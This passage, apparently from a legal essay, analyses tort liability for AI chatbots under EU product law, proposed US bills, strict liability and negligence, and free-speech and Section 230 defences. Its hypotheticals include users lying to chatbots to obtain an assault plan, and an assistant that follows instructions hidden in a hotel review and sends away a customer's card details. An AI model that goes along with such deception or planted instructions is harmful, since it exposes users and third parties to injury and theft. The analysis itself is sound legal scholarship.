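A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning. If the manufacturer retains control of the product after the sale, as a chatbot deployer usually does, courts also consider how safe it was while under that control. A company can therefore be liable if an update makes its chatbot dangerous, even if the chatbot was safe at launch.

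The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but several rules make this easier:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.
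- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, once she shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It may also have a defence if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though a company would have trouble arguing this about jailbreaks.

Under the directive, a third party's act, such as manipulating the product, does not reduce the company's liability to the injured person if that act and a defect together cause the harm. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. But a victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate liability, so the sham novelist in pattern A might recover little or nothing.

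This rule helps the woman in pattern B only after she has established a defect. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a child's. Lying to a chatbot to plan an assault does not obviously qualify. She may have to argue instead that the public is entitled to expect chatbots to resist simple lies.

The directive does not resolve the difficulty with ideas either. Its recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a reader was injured after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company sued over bad advice will cite this case. The best reply is that the chatbot's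 software generated the advice itself, while the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice.

The directive does little for the hotel customer in pattern C, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial loss. She would need a claim in contract or under national negligence law.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her with a negligence claim where national law allowed one. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised product directive therefore helps people with physical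 injuries much more than it helps people who have only lost money.

Neither change applies in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity. It is unsettled whether the Act covers software that people use over the internet.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI is a product for every US state. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General bring a new federal claim. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

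The bill would let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, it would also treat violations of safety laws as defects and let juries infer a defect from some incidents. That would give plaintiffs something like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, but in product liability.

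Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. This could leave a gap in the hardware shop case, because the retailer switched off a filter but did not retrain the model, and a court might not consider that a substantial modification. If the court did, the developer could invoke a separate rule limiting strict liability for major changes it had not authorised.

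The bill would replace state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, so a plaintiff could probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the retailer. The bill would also apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier. National Law Review notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process, since companies would face new liability for systems they had already released.

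## The case for and against strict liability

In the invented example used to explain the Hand test, a chatbot with a worthwhile filter still causes two injuries a year, at a cost of $4 million. The company is not negligent, so the injured people bear the loss, but strict liability would make the company pay. Product liability requires a defective product, but under two other doctrines a company might have to pay even if it was careful and its product had no defect.

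### Abnormally dangerous activities

A contractor who blasts rock in a city must pay for the injuries the explosions cause, even if she took every precaution. This strict liability rule grew partly out of the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under section 520 of the second Restatement of Torts, courts consider six factors when deciding whether the rule covers an activity: the size of the risk, the seriousness of the likely harm, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the place suits it, and the activity's value to the community. Section 20 of the third Restatement requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

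The first requirement excludes most misuse. The sham consultant in pattern B is not taking reasonable care when he plans an assault, so a danger that comes only from people like him does not count. Courts have reasoned similarly about guns. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not arise from improper use. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell or distribute dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), Maryland's highest court rejected the doctrine for guns but created a new form of strict liability for makers of cheap, easily hidden handguns that criminals used. The state's legislature abolished it three years later.

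A deployer keeps control of its chatbot, whereas a gun seller gives up control of the gun, so a better comparison might be *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), in which thieves blew up an explosives store in Alaska to hide their theft. The state's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable, even though the explosion was deliberate. But stored explosives, unlike an ordinary chatbot, threaten the neighbours even if nobody breaks in.

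The argument for strict liability is more plausible for the most powerful models. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing them could conceivably count as an abnormally dangerous activity, because few companies do it and the models might one day carry out cyberattacks on their own. They add that courts are quite hesitant to extend the list of such activities.

### Vicarious liability

An employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and trained them. Ramakrishnan discusses proposals to treat AI systems similarly, citing Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) and Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He points out that such proposals can look like negligence rules because liability depends on whether the AI system behaved negligently. They are strict for the company, since its own care is no defence.

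The customer whom the hardware shop's chatbot told to mix two drain cleaners would benefit. A human shop assistant who gave her that advice based on an anonymous review would have been careless, and the shop would have been liable. The woman in pattern B would gain less, because a human security expert who believed a convincing lie might not have been careless.

The law does not recognise a chatbot as a person who can commit a tort, so courts or legislators would have to decide what counts as a tort by a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with a careful human can give odd results. Suppose a medical chatbot misdiagnoses two patients in a hundred and doctors misdiagnose five, but one of the chatbot's mistakes is one no doctor would make. The company would have to pay for that mistake, even though using the chatbot led to three fewer wrong diagnoses. Comparing the chatbot with other chatbots is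 also difficult. If the newest model sets the standard, a company still running last year's model could be liable whenever the new one would have done better.

### Who pays for the two remaining injuries

The choice of rule makes an obvious difference to the injured people. It may make none to the company's precautions.

| Yearly cost in the example | Who bears it under negligence | Who bears it under strict liability |
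|---|---|---|
| Running the filter, $1.5 million | Company | Company |
| Wrongly refused requests, $0.2 million | Users | Users |
| Two remaining injuries, $4 million | The injured people | Company |
| Company's total | $1.5 million | $5.5 million |

Under strict liability, a company without a filter would owe $20 million a year, so it would buy one. It would still not pay $2 million for human review that prevents only $1 million of harm. It would make the same choices under a negligence rule if courts applied the standard correctly.

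The choice between negligence and strict liability affects whether the company should offer the service at all. The $4 million comes to 40 cents per conversation. Suppose the company earns 30 cents per conversation before paying for any injuries, and nobody else gains more from the service than they pay for it. The service does $1 million more harm than good each year. Negligence law lets it continue, while strict liability makes the company raise its price, find a safer design or shut the service down.

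Suppose each conversation also gives users and other people 50 cents of benefit that the company cannot charge for. The service would then do $4 million more good than harm each year, but under strict liability the company would still lose 10 cents on every conversation. Much of the disagreement about strict liability is over which of these cases is more realistic.

### What negligence law misses

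The economist Steven Shavell argues that negligence law controls how carefully people act but not how much they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier. Every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the choice of route negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for every injury, so he would take the long way only when the view was worth the added danger. A chatbot company can similarly increase the total risk it creates by encouraging longer conversations or advertising to lonelier people, but a jury that examines one conversation will rarely ask whether there should have been fewer.

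Courts also overlook precautions they cannot observe. A plaintiff is unlikely to learn that an engineer would have found a weakness by working one more afternoon, and a jury cannot easily blame a company for failing to invent a better safeguard. A company that pays for every injury has a reason to keep looking for weaknesses and to invent better safeguards.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made this case most fully for AI. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), as Ramakrishnan quotes it, he argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent." He thinks negligence law cannot deal with these failures because a court cannot name any reasonable precaution the company should have taken.

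Weil also argues that strict liability would make causation easier to prove. Suppose a developer tested its model for two weeks when a careful one would have tested for six, and the model then gives someone dangerous medical advice. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that four more weeks of testing would have uncovered the problem, which may be impossible. Under strict liability, she would have to prove only that the advice injured her. The woman in pattern B would still have to show that her attacker would not have succeeded without the chatbot, but she would not have to show that a better filter would have stopped him.

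Strict liability can also be defended as fair. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge held the owner of a traction engine liable after its sparks set fire to a haystack. He reasoned that if using a dangerous machine is profitable, the owner ought to pay for the damage it does, and if the profits cannot cover the damage, the owner ought to stop using it. The woman in pattern B got nothing from the chatbot, so it is hard to justify making her bear the losses it causes.

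Ramakrishnan responds that negligence law is less limited than Weil thinks, because releasing a product can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that released a dangerous model and then said nobody could have made it safe. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. In its answer in *Raine*, for example, OpenAI said it had tested the model thoroughly.

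He is probably right about a model that encourages children to kill themselves, but a similar argument about the release of ChatGPT failed in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A plaintiff who challenges the decision to release a product must show that the remaining danger outweighed all of the product's benefits, which is very hard to prove for a general assistant. Weil's criticism is still somewhat persuasive for most chatbots.

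Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would solve more of the problem of proof, but unlike strict liability, it would not help someone whose attacker manipulated the chatbot with a convincing lie.

### The answers a company would withhold

A general rule of strict liability would make companies liable for many harms that nobody thinks of as their wrongdoing, simply because they made something useful. The developer of Ramakrishnan's programming tutor would be liable if a pupil used his new skills to empty a cryptocurrency wallet. So would the developer of a model that makes sending emails much more efficient, if a criminal used it to spread malicious software to many more computers.

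His main objection is that strict liability makes a company pay all the costs of its service when it receives only part of the benefits. This could affect individual answers as well as the decision to offer the service. Suppose users ask 100,000 borderline questions a year about doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $5 to the person who asks, and one answer in a million leads to a $2 million injury, an average cost of $2 per answer. The company earns 5 cents per answer.

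A reasonable company would answer, because the $5 benefit to users exceeds the $2 in harm, and negligence law would not penalise it. Under strict liability the company would lose $1.95 on each answer, so it would train the model to refuse. Refusing would deprive users of $5 per question to prevent $2 in harm, a net loss of $300,000 a year across all the questions.

Real companies would refuse a little less readily. Users leave a service that refuses too often, so some of the $5 reaches the company through subscriptions. But most subscribers pay a flat fee, and a parent who needs to know about a dose cannot offer $2 more for the answer. If every competitor faces the same rule, the parent may not find a better service.

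The same incentive could affect which customers a company serves. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers might prefer to sell to businesses rather than the public, because some members of the public have mental health problems. He also considers a chatbot that gives a doctor a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If the developer had to pay for every death that resulted from such an error, it might not offer diagnoses at all, even if the chatbot would have saved many patients.

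These are good reasons not to charge the company for every injury, but they do not justify making the injured person pay instead. She may have received none of the benefits that justify the risk, and the people who benefited could compensate her through taxes or insurance.

### Whether subsidies could solve the problem

Shavell and Weil accept that companies cannot capture all the benefits of their products, but think negligence law is the wrong remedy. In a 2018 article, Shavell recommended combining strict liability with subsidies for beneficial activities. Weil suggested in 2024 that governments could support useful AI development with grants, tax credits and prizes, while companies would still pay for the harm they cause.

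Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many uses. He argues more convincingly that a general subsidy would leave most of the incentive to refuse in place. With a $1 million government grant, the company in the medicine example would still lose $1.95 on each borderline answer, so it could take the grant and refuse the questions.

The subsidy would have to depend on answering the right questions, so officials would need to decide which questions qualify. Alternatively, the government could pay the damages when a useful answer leads to an injury. Ramakrishnan sees a case for public compensation, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment. But he thinks it would be wasteful to make injured people sue a developer first, and he sees no obvious reason to limit such a scheme to injuries from AI.

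His argument is stronger for individual answers, but it is less clear that negligence is the better rule overall. Strict liability without a subsidy leads to too many refusals, negligence law leads to too many risky services, and nobody has measured which loss is larger. Refusals are probably the greater worry for a general assistant that answers millions of harmless questions, but the benefits that the company doesn't capture are harder to identify for a companion app designed to keep lonely teenagers talking.

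### A rule for the most dangerous capabilities

Strict liability could be limited to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Renee Henson, in *"I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds"* (2024), defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, and Weil's proposals also concern the most advanced systems. Under such a rule, a developer would be strictly liable if its model designed a new pathogen for a terrorist, but not if the model sent a criminal's emails.

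This avoids the worst results of a general rule, but it does little for the people in the four patterns, because planning a burglary and posting an address are ordinary abilities that thousands of products have.

Ramakrishnan thinks it would be hard to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous, even among those that pose serious dangers. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably qualifies. He asks how a court should classify a model that can only find weaknesses in sophisticated software, or one that can find them only in simple software. The models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, which a jury in a negligence case would already consider.

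The classification could also change with time. In April 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted that openly released Chinese models would match his company's newest hacking capabilities within 18 months. Once attackers have such models, releasing another one may mostly help network defenders. A developer strictly liable for every attack would get no credit for the attacks its model prevented.

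The line-drawing objection applies more strongly to judges than to legislators, who often set somewhat arbitrary thresholds. California's frontier AI law, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk by a number of casualties and an amount of damage. A legislature could make developers strictly liable above a similar threshold, but damage on that scale might exceed what they could pay.

### Insurance and insolvency

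Insurance could keep strict liability for occasional injuries from ruining a small company. A start-up with 100,000 conversations a year and the same filter would cause an injury about once every 50 years. Its liability would average $40,000 a year, but a single $2 million claim could close the business. An insurer could cover that risk for an annual premium somewhat above $40,000. It could also charge more to a company that refused to install the filter, which would encourage care without a lawsuit.

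Ramakrishnan worries that people can misuse a general-purpose model in too many ways for anyone to foresee or insure against. Courts have had similar doubts about suppliers of parts. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court declined to hold a maker of valves and pumps liable for asbestos in other companies' products, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown hazards of everything people might use with their products.

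This overstates what an insurer needs to know. Motor insurers estimate the number of crashes from past claims without predicting how each one will happen. Chatbots are hard to insure because there are few past claims, the models keep changing, and many injuries may happen at once. A newly published jailbreak can work on every copy of a model the same afternoon, just as a hurricane can damage every insured house in a town.

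Very large disasters create another problem for strict liability, because a company can lose no more than it has. A company worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything whether its model caused $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so it would have no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm.

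| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. The developer's total cost, including its expected loss, would be $60 million for the basic programme, $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

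Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better here because a careful company may escape liability. Its lawyers can tell executives that better tests might save the business, which they cannot say under strict liability. The figures partly support him. If the developer knew that a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, it would choose that programme, because its total cost would fall to $50 million. But if the court demanded the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer would do better to keep the basic one and risk being held liable. Neither rule can make a company spend $200 million to avoid a 1 or 2 percent risk of losing $5 billion.

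Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that regulation must supplement tort law when the possible damage exceeds a company's resources. Legislators could also require insurance. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear power plant operators to buy private insurance and, in its current form, to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but it also caps their liability.

### Punitive damages

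Weil has proposed charging developers for possible disasters before they happen. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and causes $10 million of damage. Experts testify that one in a thousand such incidents would grow into a $200 billion disaster, of which the developer could pay only $5 billion. The expected unpaid loss is one thousandth of $195 billion, or $195 million. A court could add that amount to the hospital's compensation as punitive damages, so the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

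The idea would give developers a strong reason to take small incidents seriously, but it would also change the law considerably. Courts ordinarily reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as recklessly ignoring a known danger, whereas Weil would allow them without proof of recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in this example would be almost 20 times the hospital's loss, and it would depend on an expert's guess about a disaster that has never happened.

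### Whether liability discourages companies from looking

A company that investigates its chatbot's dangers may produce the evidence an injured person needs. Ramakrishnan considers this a weakness of any tort rule. A test report can help prove that the model caused an injury and can support punitive damages by showing that the company knew of the danger.

Strict liability might encourage companies to look for faults, because a company that must pay for injuries even when it wasn't careless can save money by finding a fault early. For example, it would have good reason to fund a $1 million study that is likely to prevent $10 million of claims. Under negligence law, a company might prefer not to know about a danger that no court would expect it to discover.

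Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability makes evidence of causation more damaging, since the injured person needs little else to win. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never discover which model the criminal used. Negligence law at least gives the developer a reason to avoid the riskier release, because a jury may find that release careless. Under strict liability, releasing the model carefully is no defence, and the developer has more to gain from hiding the cause.

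These incentives vary with the product. A company that runs its own chatbot and keeps its logs will find it hard to hide the cause of an injury, so strict liability probably encourages it to investigate. The developer of an openly released model has much more to gain from not investigating. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough and that government agencies or neutral experts should make sure developers look for dangers.

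### Proposals in Congress

Bills in Congress fall on both sides of the debate. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their AI agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 7, 2026).

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act), which would set federal safety requirements and leave states free to adopt stronger ones (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This would be strict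 liability if the victim did not also have to prove carelessness. As of December 4, the draft had one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A rule about unintended actions fits some injuries much better than others. It would clearly cover a model that hacked into strangers' bank accounts after its user asked it to make money. It would probably help the woman in pattern D, whose address the forum's bot posted, if she sued the bot's developer. In pattern B, the chatbot only supplied a plan and a man carried out the assault, so a court would have to decide whether giving advice is an action against the victim. The hotel customer in pattern C was using the assistant herself, so she might not count as a third party.

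Other proposals would protect developers. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025).

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies authorised by the government check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Competition among these bodies might produce better standards than a single regulator could, but it might also lead developers to pick the most lenient body. Ball proposes safeguards against this.

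A developer that takes more than reasonable care should rarely lose a negligence case even without the shield. The shield would therefore matter mainly when a jury judged too harshly in hindsight or a certifier had approved weak safeguards. It would correct the jury's mistake in the first case, but it would protect a developer with weak safeguards in the second. In both cases, the woman in pattern B would lose her claim against the developer and get nothing in exchange.

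In 1986, Congress protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits and, in exchange, offered injured people compensation without proof of fault. The money comes from a tax on vaccines, now 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. In the invented example, a charge of 40 cents per conversation would cover the two remaining injuries. Because the charge would be the same whatever the chatbot said, it would not lead the company to refuse useful questions about medicine. It also would not give the company a reason to keep its filter running, so the certifier would have to make sure that it did.

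## Free speech and online immunity as defences

In the United States, a careless AI company may escape liability through two existing defences that do not depend on how good its safeguards were. The First Amendment stops the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. A company can raise both defences in a motion to dismiss, before it has to hand over any test results.

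### The First Amendment argument

The free-speech defence to a negligence claim has four premises:

1. A chatbot's replies are speech, or at least something its users have a right to receive.
2. Making a company pay damages for a reply burdens that speech.
3. The government may burden speech because of its content only if the speech belongs to an unprotected category, such as incitement, or if the burden is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.
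4. A harmful reply that a company carelessly failed to block ordinarily meets neither condition.

If all four are true, the woman in pattern B loses even if any reasonable company would have stopped the sham consultant's conversation.

The second premise is well established. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that an award of damages under state law can violate the First Amendment just as a criminal penalty can.

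The defence also draws on decades of failed lawsuits. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating what they had picked. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a nineteen-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), another federal appeals court ruled against the parents of three girls shot dead at school by a boy who had played violent video games and watched a violent film.

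Character Technologies relied on cases like these in *Garcia*, including suits over an Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, thought "a mountain of case-law precedent" supported the company. But in *Winter* and *James*, the judges interpreted state tort law narrowly, partly to avoid a constitutional problem, rather than holding that the Constitution barred the claims. A judge who sees no such problem with a chatbot has less reason to follow those decisions.

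If the First Amendment defence applies, few plaintiffs will overcome it by proving incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the speaker must intend to produce imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* therefore predicts that First Amendment protection for chatbot output would defeat most negligence claims.

### What the *Garcia* judge decided about speech

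In May 2025, Judge Conway accepted part of Character Technologies' argument. She held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the characters' words, and compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

The judge then declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view had not explained the similarity. She wrote that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She also drew on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which posts those are.

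The judge did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the defence again with better arguments. Instead, it asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida for permission to appeal immediately. The free-speech organisation FIRE supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The case settled before any appeals court considered the question.

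According to Eric Goldman's blog, the ruling is plainly wrong on this point because stringing words together is speech, and the harder question is who the speaker was. That criticism is persuasive. A reader can learn as much about Stoicism from a generated explanation as from a printed one, and a statute that banned chatbots from criticising the governor would surely violate the First Amendment, whoever counted as the speaker. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, makes the more careful claim that "many" outputs are protected. That qualification is needed because when the travel assistant in pattern C sends card details to a thief, it gives its user no idea or information that she could have a right to receive.

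### Design, individual advice and help with crimes

Even if chatbot replies are speech, a plaintiff can argue that her claim concerns the software rather than any idea. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction when she let the product claims proceed. Goldman considers that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and because designing an app is itself expressive. His objection works against a design claim that a character stammers and insists it is human, since that concerns how the character speaks, but not against a claim that software could spend a customer's money without her approval.

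Another reply is that a chatbot addresses a particular user, not the general public. In *Weirum*, the radio contest case, the California Supreme Court also rejected a First Amendment defence, holding that the station was still liable for physical injury even though it had caused the injury with words. The *McCollum* court distinguished that case because the station had urged particular listeners to act in real time, whereas Osbourne's songs were recorded years earlier for everyone. A chatbot that answers the sham consultant's question about one building is much closer to the radio station. It also resembles a doctor, who cannot usually defend careless advice to a patient as free speech.

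*Winter* is less helpful to a deployer than it first appears. The publisher had neither written nor edited the mushroom book, whereas a deployer's system writes the reply. The Ninth Circuit also distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be treated similarly. A chatbot's plan for getting into a particular apartment block is more like a chart than like an essay on burglary.

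Some speech that helps people commit crimes is also unprotected. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a hired killer had followed a manual for contract murder, and a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue its publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. A deployer that trained its chatbot to refuse requests for help with crimes was trying not to help criminals. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) identifies state of mind as one of the obstacles to liability for generated speech. The woman in pattern B would therefore do better to rely on the comparison with individual advice, since a doctor can be liable for carelessness alone.

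Encouraging suicide is harder to classify. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks points out that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves. Courts have treated such laws differently. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a nurse had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting, which can cover words that enable a particular person to act. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide.

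If a judge followed the Minnesota court, the sham novelist, who received a method, would find it easier to overcome a free speech defence than the lonely woman whose companion chatbot only approved of her despair. That result would be uncomfortable, since she did nothing to trick the system.

### Whose information it is under Section 230

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider." The Ninth Circuit divides the defence into three questions:

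- Is the defendant an interactive computer service?
- Does the claim treat it as a publisher or speaker?
- Did someone else provide the information?

The company is immune only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If a man posts a threat on Facebook, Meta can answer yes to each, and only the man is liable. A chatbot company will struggle with the last question, whether someone else provided the information. Its own system wrote the reply, and the statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

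Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, does not think it protects chatbots. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Asked about the statute in the Senate that year, Sam Altman replied, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," Semafor reported.

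A company can argue that a model only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* says this argument should fail if the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That reasoning suits defamation better than pattern B, because every fact in the consultant's plan may already have been online. But a journalist who assembles published facts into a new article is still its author, and the chatbot similarly contributed by turning those facts into a plan for one man.

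#### How the system's design affects immunity

Henderson and colleagues argue that immunity depends on technical details. They compare models that generate text freely, systems that only quote, systems that retrieve documents before they answer, and models trained on human feedback. In the hardware shop example, Section 230 probably protects the shop if its website displays the poisoned product review, because a stranger wrote it. The shop still has a good argument for immunity if the chatbot quotes the review word for word and names its source. That argument is weak if the chatbot turns the review into its own advice to mix two drain cleaners.

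This gives companies a reason to have chatbots quote their sources, which may help a careful reader. It could also reward companies for repeating dangerous text unchecked. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and blanket liability, and want the law to encourage specific technical safety improvements.

#### Content supplied by the manipulator

Manipulation strengthens the company's argument because part of the harmful material comes from someone else. Reason quotes Goldman's suggestion that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators," a status without clear precedent. But two parties can both be responsible "in part" for the same text, so proving that the user helped create it does not rule out the company's responsibility.

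Courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied a flat-sharing website immunity for requiring users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and for using the answers to match them. The website kept its immunity for comments that users wrote in an open text box.

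In pattern D, the forum's members supplied the woman's address. If they told the bot to repeat an exact sentence, as users did with Tay, the deployer could compare the bot to that text box. The comparison fails for threats the bot composed itself, and it is weak for the messages in which the bot sent her address to anyone who mentioned her. In pattern C, Section 230 probably protects the website that hosted the hotel review. The customer's claim against the assistant's deployer does not treat it as the review's publisher, because she objects that its software followed instructions in the review and sent away her card details.

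The sham consultant lied and asked a question, but the chatbot produced the plan. Jess Miers, another legal scholar quoted by Reason, thinks liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. That is a good point about breach, which a jury can already consider. But Section 230 would protect a company just as fully if it had no safeguards.

### Claims about design and known dangers

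A plaintiff can also win on the second question by showing that the claim does not treat the company as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men died when their car left a Wisconsin road at more than 100 miles an hour. One had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter shortly before the crash. Their parents alleged that Snapchat's reward system led users to believe they would earn something for reaching 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents were suing Snap over the design of its own product, as they might sue any manufacturer, and the claim did not depend on anyone else's messages. The court added that they could not have sued Snap for publishing other users' videos of speeding.

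The same court let a woman sue a modelling website in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). She alleged that the company knew two men were using the site to find women to rape and failed to warn her. Jane Doe can cite this ruling against OpenAI because her complaint that the company restored a dangerous user's account does not require a court to treat it as the publisher of anything he wrote.

The two defences are also hard to combine. If a company invokes the First Amendment by calling a chatbot's reply its own speech, it weakens its claim under Section 230 that someone else provided the reply. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and therefore not protected by Section 230. A company can partly avoid this problem by relying on users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did, because it then need not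 say who is speaking.

### The defences in the 2025 and 2026 cases

OpenAI invoked Section 230 against the Raines in November 2025, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Character Technologies had not used it against Garcia, and Judge Conway's order does not discuss it. No ruling on the First Amendment dispute in the Florida State University case had emerged by early December 2026.

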